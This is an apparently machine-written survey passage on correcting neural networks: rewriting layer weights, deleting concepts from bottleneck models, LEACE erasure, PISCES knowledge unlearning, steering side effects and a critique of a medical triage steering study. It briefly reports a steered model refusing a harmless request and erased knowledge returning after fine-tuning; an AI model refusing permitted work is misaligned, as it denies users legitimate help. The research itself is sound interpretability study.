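The most careful activation edit for the lesion classifier measured the ruler with v = (0, 1.25) and subtracted that many units of r = (0.6, 0.8). The classifier then computed its score with the weights u = (1, 1). Both steps are linear, so they combine into one:

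u·(h − (v·h)r) = (u − (u·r)v)·h

Since u·r is 1.4, the new weights are (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0, 1.25) = (1, −0.75). A unit of ruler now changes the score by 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, while a unit of irregular border still adds 1. Case A scores −1.5 and Case B scores 1, the same as with the activation edit. Case C also scores 1.

The negative weight cancels the 0.6 that each unit of ruler adds to h₁. Setting the second weight to zero instead would leave this contribution in place. Correcting the activation with a probe for rulers alone has the same weakness.

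The same algebra works deeper in a network, where the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights. In a transformer, many later layers read from the residual stream, so the analyst has to change the weights in each of them. Edits that depend on a threshold, such as conditional steering, aren't linear, so they can't be rewritten as new weights in this way.

### Rewriting a rule

Sometimes the right correction is to make a model treat one concept as another. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) edits an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training data. The edit changes one layer so that it processes "snowy road" the way it processes "road".

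Their method treats the layer as a memory that maps keys (its inputs at each position in the image) to values (its outputs). To get an example, they took a picture of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. The keys come from the snowy version and the values from the original, so the edit teaches the layer to give its usual output for a road when it receives snow. The change to the weights has the form

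W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the snow keys, and C summarises how the keys of other images vary. The method adjusts only Λ. If the layer is linear, the edit changes its output for a key k by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹d and k. C⁻¹d is therefore a reading direction for snow, and Λ is a writing direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the components that are common in other keys, so the edit has little effect on images without snow. Σ⁻¹ plays a similar role in Fisher's linear discriminant.

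Editing the classifier with this one artificial example reduced its errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The researchers also checked 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, including images from classes such as "ski", where snow may be useful evidence. Accuracy on these images fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

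The same method removed a shortcut from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had classified household objects as iPods when a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was attached to them. Editing the model to process the written word as if it were a blank area fixed all of these errors. Fine-tuning corrected many of them but damaged other behaviour. For example, the model could start to associate the word with the object in the training picture.

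In a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used software to find concepts such as wheels in existing pictures and change their texture, for example to wood. Editing the network with three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class it was trained on but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. Editing needs more data than this comparison suggests, because the researchers chose the layer and other settings using altered pictures from many classes.

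For the lesion classifier, the analyst could paste a ruler into a photograph and map "skin with ruler" to "skin". She has to be sure that no class depends on the concept, because the edit applies everywhere. Santurkar and colleagues give the same warning about snow.

### Deleting concepts from a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, each concept has its own weight in the final step, so setting a weight to zero can be enough to remove a concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this possible for ordinary networks. They train a CAV for each concept, measure the network's activations along these CAVs, and train a sparse linear classifier on the results. For one skin-lesion network, a classifier using eight medical concepts nearly matched the original, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.947 compared with 0.963. Here, AUROC is the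 probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

When the concepts are not enough, a hybrid version adds a second linear classifier directly on the activations to make up for what the concepts miss. This restores most of the lost accuracy, but a deleted concept can still influence the answer through the second classifier.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested deleting a concept's weight on ten tasks in which a class had a shortcut. In one, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but the test pictures did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In some runs they also scaled up the remaining weights so that the total size of the weights stayed the same. If the weights were 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood", the new weights would be 0, 4 and 2. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

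| | Before | Deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test-like pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the rescaling. The hybrid improved less, as one would expect if its second classifier still used the shortcut.

The researchers then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to choose which concepts to delete in nine such tasks, without telling them what the shortcut was. For each task, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They deleted between three and four on average and took about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Fine-tuning on pictures like those in the test raised it to 82.4%.

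These results suggest that people can spot many shortcuts from a short list of names. But the accuracy covers only the affected class, so it does not show whether the model began to misclassify other pictures as that class.

A language model can also propose the new weights. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a misclassified picture with the most important concepts and their weights, and asked it to correct the error without affecting other pictures. Its changes were often too large and caused errors on pictures the classifier had got right, so the researchers searched for a smaller change in the same direction, using the test set to find the best one. When they used the training set instead, the edit always fixed the chosen picture but sometimes caused new errors.

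### Retraining after deletion

Deletion can fail even if the analyst chooses the right concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons. The remaining concepts may contain some of the deleted information, as h₁ does in the lesion classifier. The model may also have relied so heavily on the shortcut that it never learned to use anything else.

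Training the model again on the same data doesn't solve this, because the shortcut still predicts the answer there. In one bird classifier, ordinary retraining replaced the deleted background concepts with "water" and "bamboo". Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data in three steps:

1. Use the model's own concept scores to estimate how much of each deleted concept every training image contains.
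2. Give each image a weight so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the class.
3. Add deleted concepts to some images, mainly those with low weights, without changing their labels.

To calculate the weights, the method makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link between labels and concepts. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that an image's concept scores and class label come from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is η / (1 − η).

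Suppose a dataset contains photographs of 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions, and a ruler appears in 40 of the malignant photographs but only 10 of the benign ones. After shuffling, we would expect 25 photographs of each combination. Malignant photographs with a ruler and benign ones without therefore get a weight of 25/40 = 0.625, and the other two groups get 25/10 = 2.5. Each group now counts as 25 photographs, so the presence of a ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

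Six people chose concepts to delete from two kinds of bottleneck model. The method retrains all of PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, but only the final linear step of the post-hoc model. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group of images where it does worst.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
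| Original | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deletion and weighting | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion made the post-hoc models much worse, perhaps because they had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and few useful ones remained. CBDebug consistently improved results, but by varying amounts. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the standard deviation between sessions was about 16 points, and weighting alone did slightly better than the full method.

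When a language model chose the concepts, CBDebug raised the AUROC on skin lesions from 39.3% to 58.0%. Random guessing gives 50%, so even the corrected model was far from useful. The method also assumes that an undesirable concept is undesirable for every class.

An analyst could apply the weighting to an ordinary network, without a bottleneck, by using a CAV to estimate how strongly the ruler concept is present. Augmentative ClArC also breaks the link between the shortcut and the class, by adding the shortcut to examples of every class.

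### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

Concept erasure aims to remove the information a classifier could use to detect a concept. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can do no better than guessing from how common the concept is if and only if activations with and without the concept have the same average. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so equal averages give both groups the same average score.

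Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. If a concept is either present or absent, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − (v·(h − μ))(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ is the overall average, μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means, and v is the Fisher discriminant, scaled so that v·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1. LEACE therefore measures the concept with a classifier's direction and edits along the difference of means. If rulers are unrelated to borders in the lesion photographs, LEACE makes the same correction as the careful edit, except that it sets every photograph's ruler reading to the average instead of zero. This difference shifts all scores by the same amount, so the analyst has to adjust the threshold. She can then build the edit into the next layer's weights.

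*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to remove a concept is a special case of LEACE in which the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. In other cases, LEACE usually makes a smaller edit than a perpendicular projection would.

The researchers tested LEACE on activations from BERT, a language model. A classifier used these activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, the researchers measured the gap between the genders in how often the classifier correctly identified its members. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 15.8 points.

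A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over all biographies, while the averages among nurses, for example, can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept over the whole dataset from erasing it within each group of the task, such as a profession. The distinction matters for the lesion classifier if doctors lay rulers beside suspicious lesions, because LEACE would then also remove some evidence of cancer. Subtracting an unmatched difference of means has the same problem, and matching the photographs by type of lesion helps with both methods.

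Equalizing the averages also leaves some information about rulers in the readings. Suppose three photographs with rulers have readings of −1, −1 and 2 after the edit, and three without rulers all have readings of 0. Both groups average 0, but a rule that looks for readings other than 0 finds every ruler. The order of the readings is informative too. If we compare each photograph with a ruler to each one without, the one without has the higher reading in two thirds of the pairs. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and might learn to use such differences.

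The researchers erased a concept from a whole network by applying LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the previous edits had changed. They used this to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. Erasing this information from LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so much of that method's effect must have been damage unrelated to parts of speech.

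LEACE may also have caused some unintended damage. After it erased information about parts of speech, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, had a loss of 3.20. Predicting each token only from how common it is gives a lower loss of 2.66, and losing information about parts of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context.

### Erasing knowledge from the parameters

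Removing what a language model knows about a subject, such as Harry Potter, is a different task from hiding an attribute such as gender. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this with a method called PISCES, which edits the MLPs. An MLP's output at a token is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector of weights, and its neuron strength aᵢ depends on the input. Because the MLP's output is a sum of these vectors scaled by their strengths, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also split each vᵢ into features.

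PISCES first finds features whose decoder vectors favour or suppress tokens related to the concept, and a person checks the selection. It then picks the weight vectors in which these features are strongest, sets the features to negative values, and replaces each vector with its reconstruction. It leaves the other vectors alone because every reconstruction adds a small error.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit individual facts, and with RMU and ELM, which fine-tune the model to forget. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, for Gemma and then Llama. For the last column, they measured accuracy after fine-tuning the edited models on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed from the text.

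| | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

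In Llama, PISCES and RMU look almost equally good until the last column, where nearly all the knowledge RMU erased returns. PISCES is more durable, but models edited with it still recovered half or more of their original accuracy without seeing the answers. Some of the knowledge must have survived the edit, possibly in the attention layers, which PISCES doesn't change. It would be risky to rely on such an edit to keep dangerous knowledge from someone who can fine-tune the model.

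*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compares PISCES, RMU and another method, CRISP, on eight concepts. Gemma's remaining accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.5% with PISCES, 8.2% with RMU and 2.5% with CRISP. In Llama, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. PISCES therefore has no clear advantage in how completely it suppresses answers.

PISCES's success also depends on the dictionary. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which did not. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when erasing a concept involved many features, probably because the reconstruction errors added up.

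### Keeping a direction out of fine-tuning

Preventing a model from learning a shortcut may be easier than removing the shortcut later. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, the analyst projects an unwanted direction out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. The model cannot lower its loss by using that direction, so it has to learn the task another way. The analyst switches the projection off after training.

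The lesion classifier shows why this can work. Suppose its final weights start at zero and it trains on activations from which we have projected out r. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of an edited activation, which is perpendicular to r. The weights therefore end up perpendicular to r too, proportional to (1, −0.75). With these weights, rulers don't affect the output, and removing the projection after training doesn't change it. Projecting out r after training made the classifier miss cancers, but projecting it out during training lets the weights adapt.

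But if training starts from the old weights (1, 1), the method does not remove the existing shortcut. The training steps never move the weights along r, so they cannot change the 1.4 points that each unit of ruler adds. The method is better suited to preventing a problem that fine-tuning would introduce, such as emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues report that it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. The analyst must identify the direction beforehand or find it in a trial run.

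SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes features after training. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then found the SAE features that most affected its answers, had a person decide which of them concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then relied mainly on profession, and retraining its final step with the features still off improved it further. SHIFT does not require biographies of male nurses or female professors, but someone has to recognise the unwanted features from the texts that activate them.

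### Where to edit, and how often

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a model appears to store a fact are not the ones where the fact can be edited most successfully. They located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts the part of a prompt that names the subject, restores the original activation at one layer, and measures how far the right answer recovers. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results did.

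One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model normally retrieves it. Many layers add to the residual stream, so editing any one of several could produce the new answer. An analyst should therefore try several layers and compare the results, even if a diagnosis points clearly to one. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

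A model in use may need many corrections, and their small side effects can accumulate. Santurkar and colleagues accepted edits that lowered overall accuracy by up to 0.25 percentage points. If such losses added up, twenty edits could lower accuracy by five points, even though each was acceptable on its own. Later edits can also undo earlier ones if their directions overlap.

The results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit illustrate the risk, since erasing a concept with them means editing many separate facts. Gemma kept only 57% of its original accuracy on general knowledge afterwards. The researchers did not vary the number of facts, so part of the damage may have another cause. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested repeated editing directly and found that current methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits to individual facts. For a classifier with a few known shortcuts, the analyst can avoid some of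 this damage by keeping the original weights and calculating all the corrections together.

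## Testing a correction before relying on it

An analyst designs a correction around errors she already knows about, and it will usually fix those. She also needs to know whether it fixes similar errors she has not seen, and whether it breaks answers that were right. In the lesion classifier, the first three activation edits all corrected Case A, but two of them make the classifier miss cancers, which the analyst could see only by testing them on Cases B and C.

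### A test protocol

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want a correction to beat ordinary alternatives, work outside the setting in which someone developed it, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. For the lesion classifier, a test along these lines could have seven parts:

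1. Errors to fix: benign lesions with rulers that the classifier calls malignant. None of these photographs should have played a part in finding the direction or choosing the strength.
2. Matched cases that were right: cancers with rulers, and lesions of both kinds without rulers.
3. Unseen variants: other rulers, cameras and hospitals. For a language model, these would include reworded questions.
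4. General ability: accuracy on everything else the model does, judged on complete answers if it writes text.
5. Several strengths, including zero. A run at zero strength shows how many answers change for reasons unrelated to the edit, such as random sampling.
6. Random directions of equal size, at every strength the analyst tries for the real one.
7. Prompting and fine-tuning, where the model allows them. Both beat most kinds of steering on AxBench.

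The matched cases need to be numerous. If an edit breaks none of 60, the share it breaks in use could still be about 5%. The analyst also has to weigh fixes and breaks by how common each kind of case is. Let s be the share of cancers that the classifier detects now, f the share of missed cancers that the edit fixes, and b the share of detected cancers that it breaks. Among n cancers, the number detected changes by

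n((1 − s)f − sb)

Suppose the classifier detects 90 of 100 cancers. An edit that fixes 20% of the misses but breaks 3% of the detections gains 2 detections and loses 2.7, so the classifier detects fewer cancers overall. New false alarms among the benign lesions need to be counted separately.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Running all these tests on every candidate feature takes a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined whether statistics that need less computation can identify features likely to behave well. For each of 300 SAE features in each of four language models, Duan added the feature's decoder vector once, at the last token of many short texts, and measured two things.

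The first is stability. If Δᵢ is the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens in text i, and Δ̄ is the average change, then

stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The first measure is 1 if the push changes the scores along the same line in every text. The second measure, collateral, is the number of features in a later layer whose strength changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores.

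The predictors, which can be computed without steering, include how close a feature's decoder vector is to those of other features, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its decoder vector favours particular output tokens. On features left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across models. The predictors did not predict stability in Gemma 2 2B, where the correlation was 0.03.

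Duan then used the predictions to choose 25 to 32 "clean" features and the same number of "messy" ones for each model, and steered with them on new texts. The table gives the averages for clean features first, then for messy ones.

| | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
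| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

In Llama, the clean features disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect, a useful reduction. But they were not reliably more stable, and a stability of 0.22 means that the same push had quite different effects in different texts. The clean features improved on both measures only in GPT-2.

The best single predictor also varied between models. Crowding among decoder vectors was most informative in GPT-2, and the effect on output tokens was most informative for collateral in Llama. An analyst with a new model would therefore first have to steer a sample of its features to learn which statistics matter. The method can shorten the list of candidates, but it measures the effect of a single small push at one token, not whether the model's answers become more accurate.

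### Later layers that counteract an edit

A correction can also fail because later layers counteract it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that switching off one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in unedited models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network.

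The strength of this response depends on the direction. Suppose a small push d into a layer changes that layer's own contribution by roughly λd. What remains in the stream afterwards is

d + λd = (1 + λ)d

If λ is −1, the next layer cancels the push, and if λ is 0.5, it increases the push by 50%. Patrawala and colleagues found many values of λ near −1 and a smaller group near 0.5 among the main components of the previous layer's contribution. They suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. Such removal would help explain why steering often requires pushes far larger than a feature's normal strength.

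Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations along a circle and measured how fast the output changed several layers later. It changed slowly in regions around ordinary activations and fast at the boundaries between these regions. Within a region, the layers bring different activations closer together, so a push that stays inside may have little effect, while a slightly larger one crosses the boundary and changes the model's behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into the region typical of refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

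If this picture is right, the best strength should differ from one input to the next. One experiment tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using either a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens from Wikipedia or a strength adjusted to place each activation in the middle of the neighbouring region. On new Wikipedia text, the next token was Chinese in 68.1% of cases with the fixed strength and 69.1% with the adjusted one. On other web text, the figures were 74.8% and 77.9%. The gain is modest, but larger on the kind of text not used for tuning. A strength that works on the analyst's own data may therefore be wrong elsewhere, which is one reason to include unseen variants.

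Some compensation is visible only in longer answers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while steered towards "body positions", it began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability. It restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in under 1% of answers. Llama never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

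The model seems to react mainly to the off-topic text it has written. An unsteered copy given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in that comparison. After correcting itself, however, the steered model stayed on the subject better than a comparable on-topic opening could explain. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because stronger steering made the text repetitive. These experiments used distracting topics, so they don't establish that a model would resist a useful correction. Still, testing only the next token, as many steering studies do, can overstate how long an edit keeps working.

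### Four methods on a triage task

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of steering to the same errors in a medical task. They asked language models to read 400 short descriptions of patients and recommend urgent action where necessary. Doctors had judged that 144 of the patients faced a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and that the other 256 did not. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the model's answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

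The tests of concept steering used Steerling-8B, a language model with concepts built in, and the tests of the other methods used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model. Before any steering, Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen detected 65. The table shows the main results, which for Steerling cover only the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor.

| Model and edit | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
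|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high natural values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
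| Qwen, random vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 learned without labels, and a remainder for everything else. For each patient, Basu and colleagues selected the 20 named concepts most closely associated with detecting that patient's kind of hazard and set them to values between 0 and 1. They wanted the model to detect more hazards, yet setting the concepts to zero worked best. Changing random concepts worked about as well.

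However, Steerling could barely tell hazards from harmless cases even before the correction. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. After the researchers switched off random concepts, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had detected. Its original detections were therefore mostly luck, and almost any disturbance would have changed which hazards it detected. The selected concepts were also about equally active in detected and missed hazards, with averages of 0.053 and 0.051.

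Steerling was an odd choice for this task. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that it is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues describe its named concepts as medical, but Nguyen's main example is landlord-tenant law. In Guide Labs' own test on 100 concepts, steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The concepts can evidently change what Steerling writes about, but that doesn't mean they can make it judge urgency correctly.

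**SAE features.** No ready-made SAE dictionary existed for Qwen, so the researchers trained one with 16,384 features and about 117 million weights on 62,662 activations from the 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active per token, compared with at most a few hundred in the dictionaries for Claude, Gemma and Qwen3. This suggests that the dictionary did not separate concepts well. Of its features, 3,695 differed significantly between hazards and harmless cases, which is unsurprising if each concept is spread over many features.

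Clamping the top 20 features to their average strength in detected hazards, or to twice that, changed none of the 144 verdicts. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated. But Patrawala and colleagues measured only a partial reversal, which seems unlikely to restore every verdict. The change may have been too small, since 20 features account for little of an activation with 1,455 active ones. A programming error that kept the edit from reaching the later layers would also give this result. Checking whether clamping changed the next-token probabilities at all would help narrow down the cause.

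**Steering vectors.** The last two methods both scale the difference of means between detected and missed hazards to length 1 and add a multiple of it at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The researchers chose layer 22 by tracking how highly the model ranked words such as "911" and "ambulance" at each layer. These words ranked low even for detected hazards, but this is weak evidence about what the model had recognised, because at the end of the prompt it is predicting the first word of its answer, which would rarely be "ambulance".

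At strength 1, each vector, including the random one, broke as many detections as it fixed misses. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with steering, because the original answers, which define the 79 misses and 65 detections, came from random sampling, while the steered model always chose the most probable token. A run at zero strength would have measured the effect of this difference.

Stronger pushes give better evidence that the direction matters. At strength 5, the layer-23 vector produced a net gain of 10 detections, while the random vector produced a net loss of 6. The best result, a net gain of 15 at strength 10, has no random control because the researchers ran out of computing time. They also built the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on. A difference of means picks up peculiarities of the cases used to compute it, so the gain on new patients could be smaller.

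### How much the model knew

Basu and colleagues compare two different kinds of measure to conclude that Qwen encodes far more information about hazards than its answers reflect. A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while Qwen's answers detected 45.1% of hazards, a difference they describe as a gap of 53 percentage points. The AUROC depends only on how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases. The 45.1% is a sensitivity, the share of hazards that Qwen flagged, and it depends on how readily Qwen flags a case.

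A fairer comparison would use the probe's sensitivity. The probe was right on 96.25% of the 400 cases, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have detected 129 of 144, or about 90%. The probe therefore detects many more hazards than the phrase search found in Qwen's answers, but this doesn't establish that the difference reflects Qwen's knowledge.

One reason for doubt is that the cases came from two sources. A doctor wrote 200 of them, including 132 of the hazards, and the other 200 were real messages from patients, with only 12 hazards. Suppose a probe could recognise only the source and always ranked the doctor's cases higher. A random hazard comes from the doctor's cases with probability 132/144 = 0.917, and a random harmless case with probability 68/256 = 0.266. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

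0.917 × 0.734 + ½(0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83

The real probe did better than this, but part of its success could come from differences in writing style between sources. Testing it separately within each source would remove this advantage.

The probe also reached an AUROC of 96% at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. A classifier trained on the doctors' labels may therefore be able to identify most hazards from the words in the descriptions alone. Qwen received no such labels. Comparing the probe with a classifier that only counts words would show how much the activations add.

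The other side of the comparison is also unreliable, because the phrase search missed many good answers. It matched "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined search, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45.1% (65 of 144 hazards) to 72.9% (105 hazards). Another 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, for which urgent medical help isn't an obvious answer.

Basu and colleagues argue that this problem does not bias their results because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But if about 40 of the 79 "misses" already recommended suitable action, steering could turn them into "corrections" just by changing their wording. The 19 corrections need to be recounted, either with the better search or by doctors who read the answers.

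### From test cases to patients

About 6% of the real messages contained a hazard. Among 1,000 patients with 60 hazards, Qwen would detect 27 and miss 33 at the rates from the original phrase search. The strongest vector would turn 24.1% of the misses (about 8) into detections and 6.2% of the detections (about 2) into misses. Qwen would then detect 33 of the 60 hazards, a little more than half.

This calculation leaves out the other 940 patients. Before steering, Qwen correctly raised no alarm for 84.4% of the harmless cases, which would be about 793 of these patients. Basu and colleagues don't report how steering changed these answers. If it turned 1% of them into alarms, there would be about 8 new false alarms, or about one for each additional hazard caught. If it changed them as often as it corrected missed hazards, there would be about 190 new false alarms. A vector that makes Qwen recommend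 urgent action more readily for everyone could produce the same 19 corrections.

The comparison with simpler methods is also incomplete. The researchers added a warning about signs of urgency to Steerling's prompt but did not try this with Qwen, which follows instructions better. They left fine-tuning for future work, along with using the probe to alert a person instead of steering the model. Their title claims that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors", but the results show only that one poorly trained dictionary had no effect, one model had little skill to correct, and one kind of vector showed a modest benefit that still needs testing on new patients.

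## Using diagnosis and editing to find more concepts

An analyst needs to know which concept is causing an error before she can correct the model along that concept's direction. If the lesion classifier relies on a concept nobody has thought of, that concept may be missing from both her list of labelled concepts and the dictionary. Diagnosis and editing might help find these missing concepts, because every attempt to repair a model also tests the concepts used in the repair.

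The argument is that if errors remain after someone has corrected every known concept, a concept is missing. If an edit along a new direction fixes those errors, that supports the direction. If it doesn't, the direction or its label is wrong. Each result comes from the model's own answers, so it can guide the next search without a hand-labelled dictionary. People would therefore learn more of a model's concepts as they used and repaired it.

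### From leftover errors to a candidate

Suppose the analyst knows only the direction for "irregular border". In Case A, the benign lesion with a ruler, that direction leaves a remainder of (0, 1.6). If other benign lesions that the classifier misclassifies as malignant have similar remainders, and correctly classified benign lesions do not, (0, 1) is a candidate direction for the missing concept. She looks at the photographs with the largest remainders and sees that they contain rulers.

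Setting the second coordinate to zero gives the right answer in all three cases, with scores of −0.3 for Case A, 1 for Case B and 2.2 for Case C. But the candidate is only the ruler's reading direction, so the edit removes only part of the ruler, and the rest still counts as border. If Case A contained three units of ruler instead of two, the classifier would still classify it as malignant after the edit.

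If border irregularity is unrelated to rulers, the analyst can use this failure to recover the full writing direction, (0.6, 0.8), by measuring how much the first coordinate rises with each unit of ruler. The loop works here only because she tested a case with more ruler than the ones she started from.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*Measuring What Matters* uses synthetic benchmarks to test what happens when a concept is missing. Bottleneck models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types, using body parts as concepts. One of the true concepts was whether the feet were pointy or flat. Feet came in ten shapes, but the training pictures showed only six. The "discovered" concept set imitated the list annotators would make from such a sample, so it had a separate concept for each of the six shapes and none for "pointy".

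The table shows the percentage of robots that a standard bottleneck model classified correctly.

| | True concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| After correcting every concept | 92.0 | 85.7 |
| Same, familiar feet only | 93 | 92 |
| Same, unfamiliar feet only | 91 | 77 |

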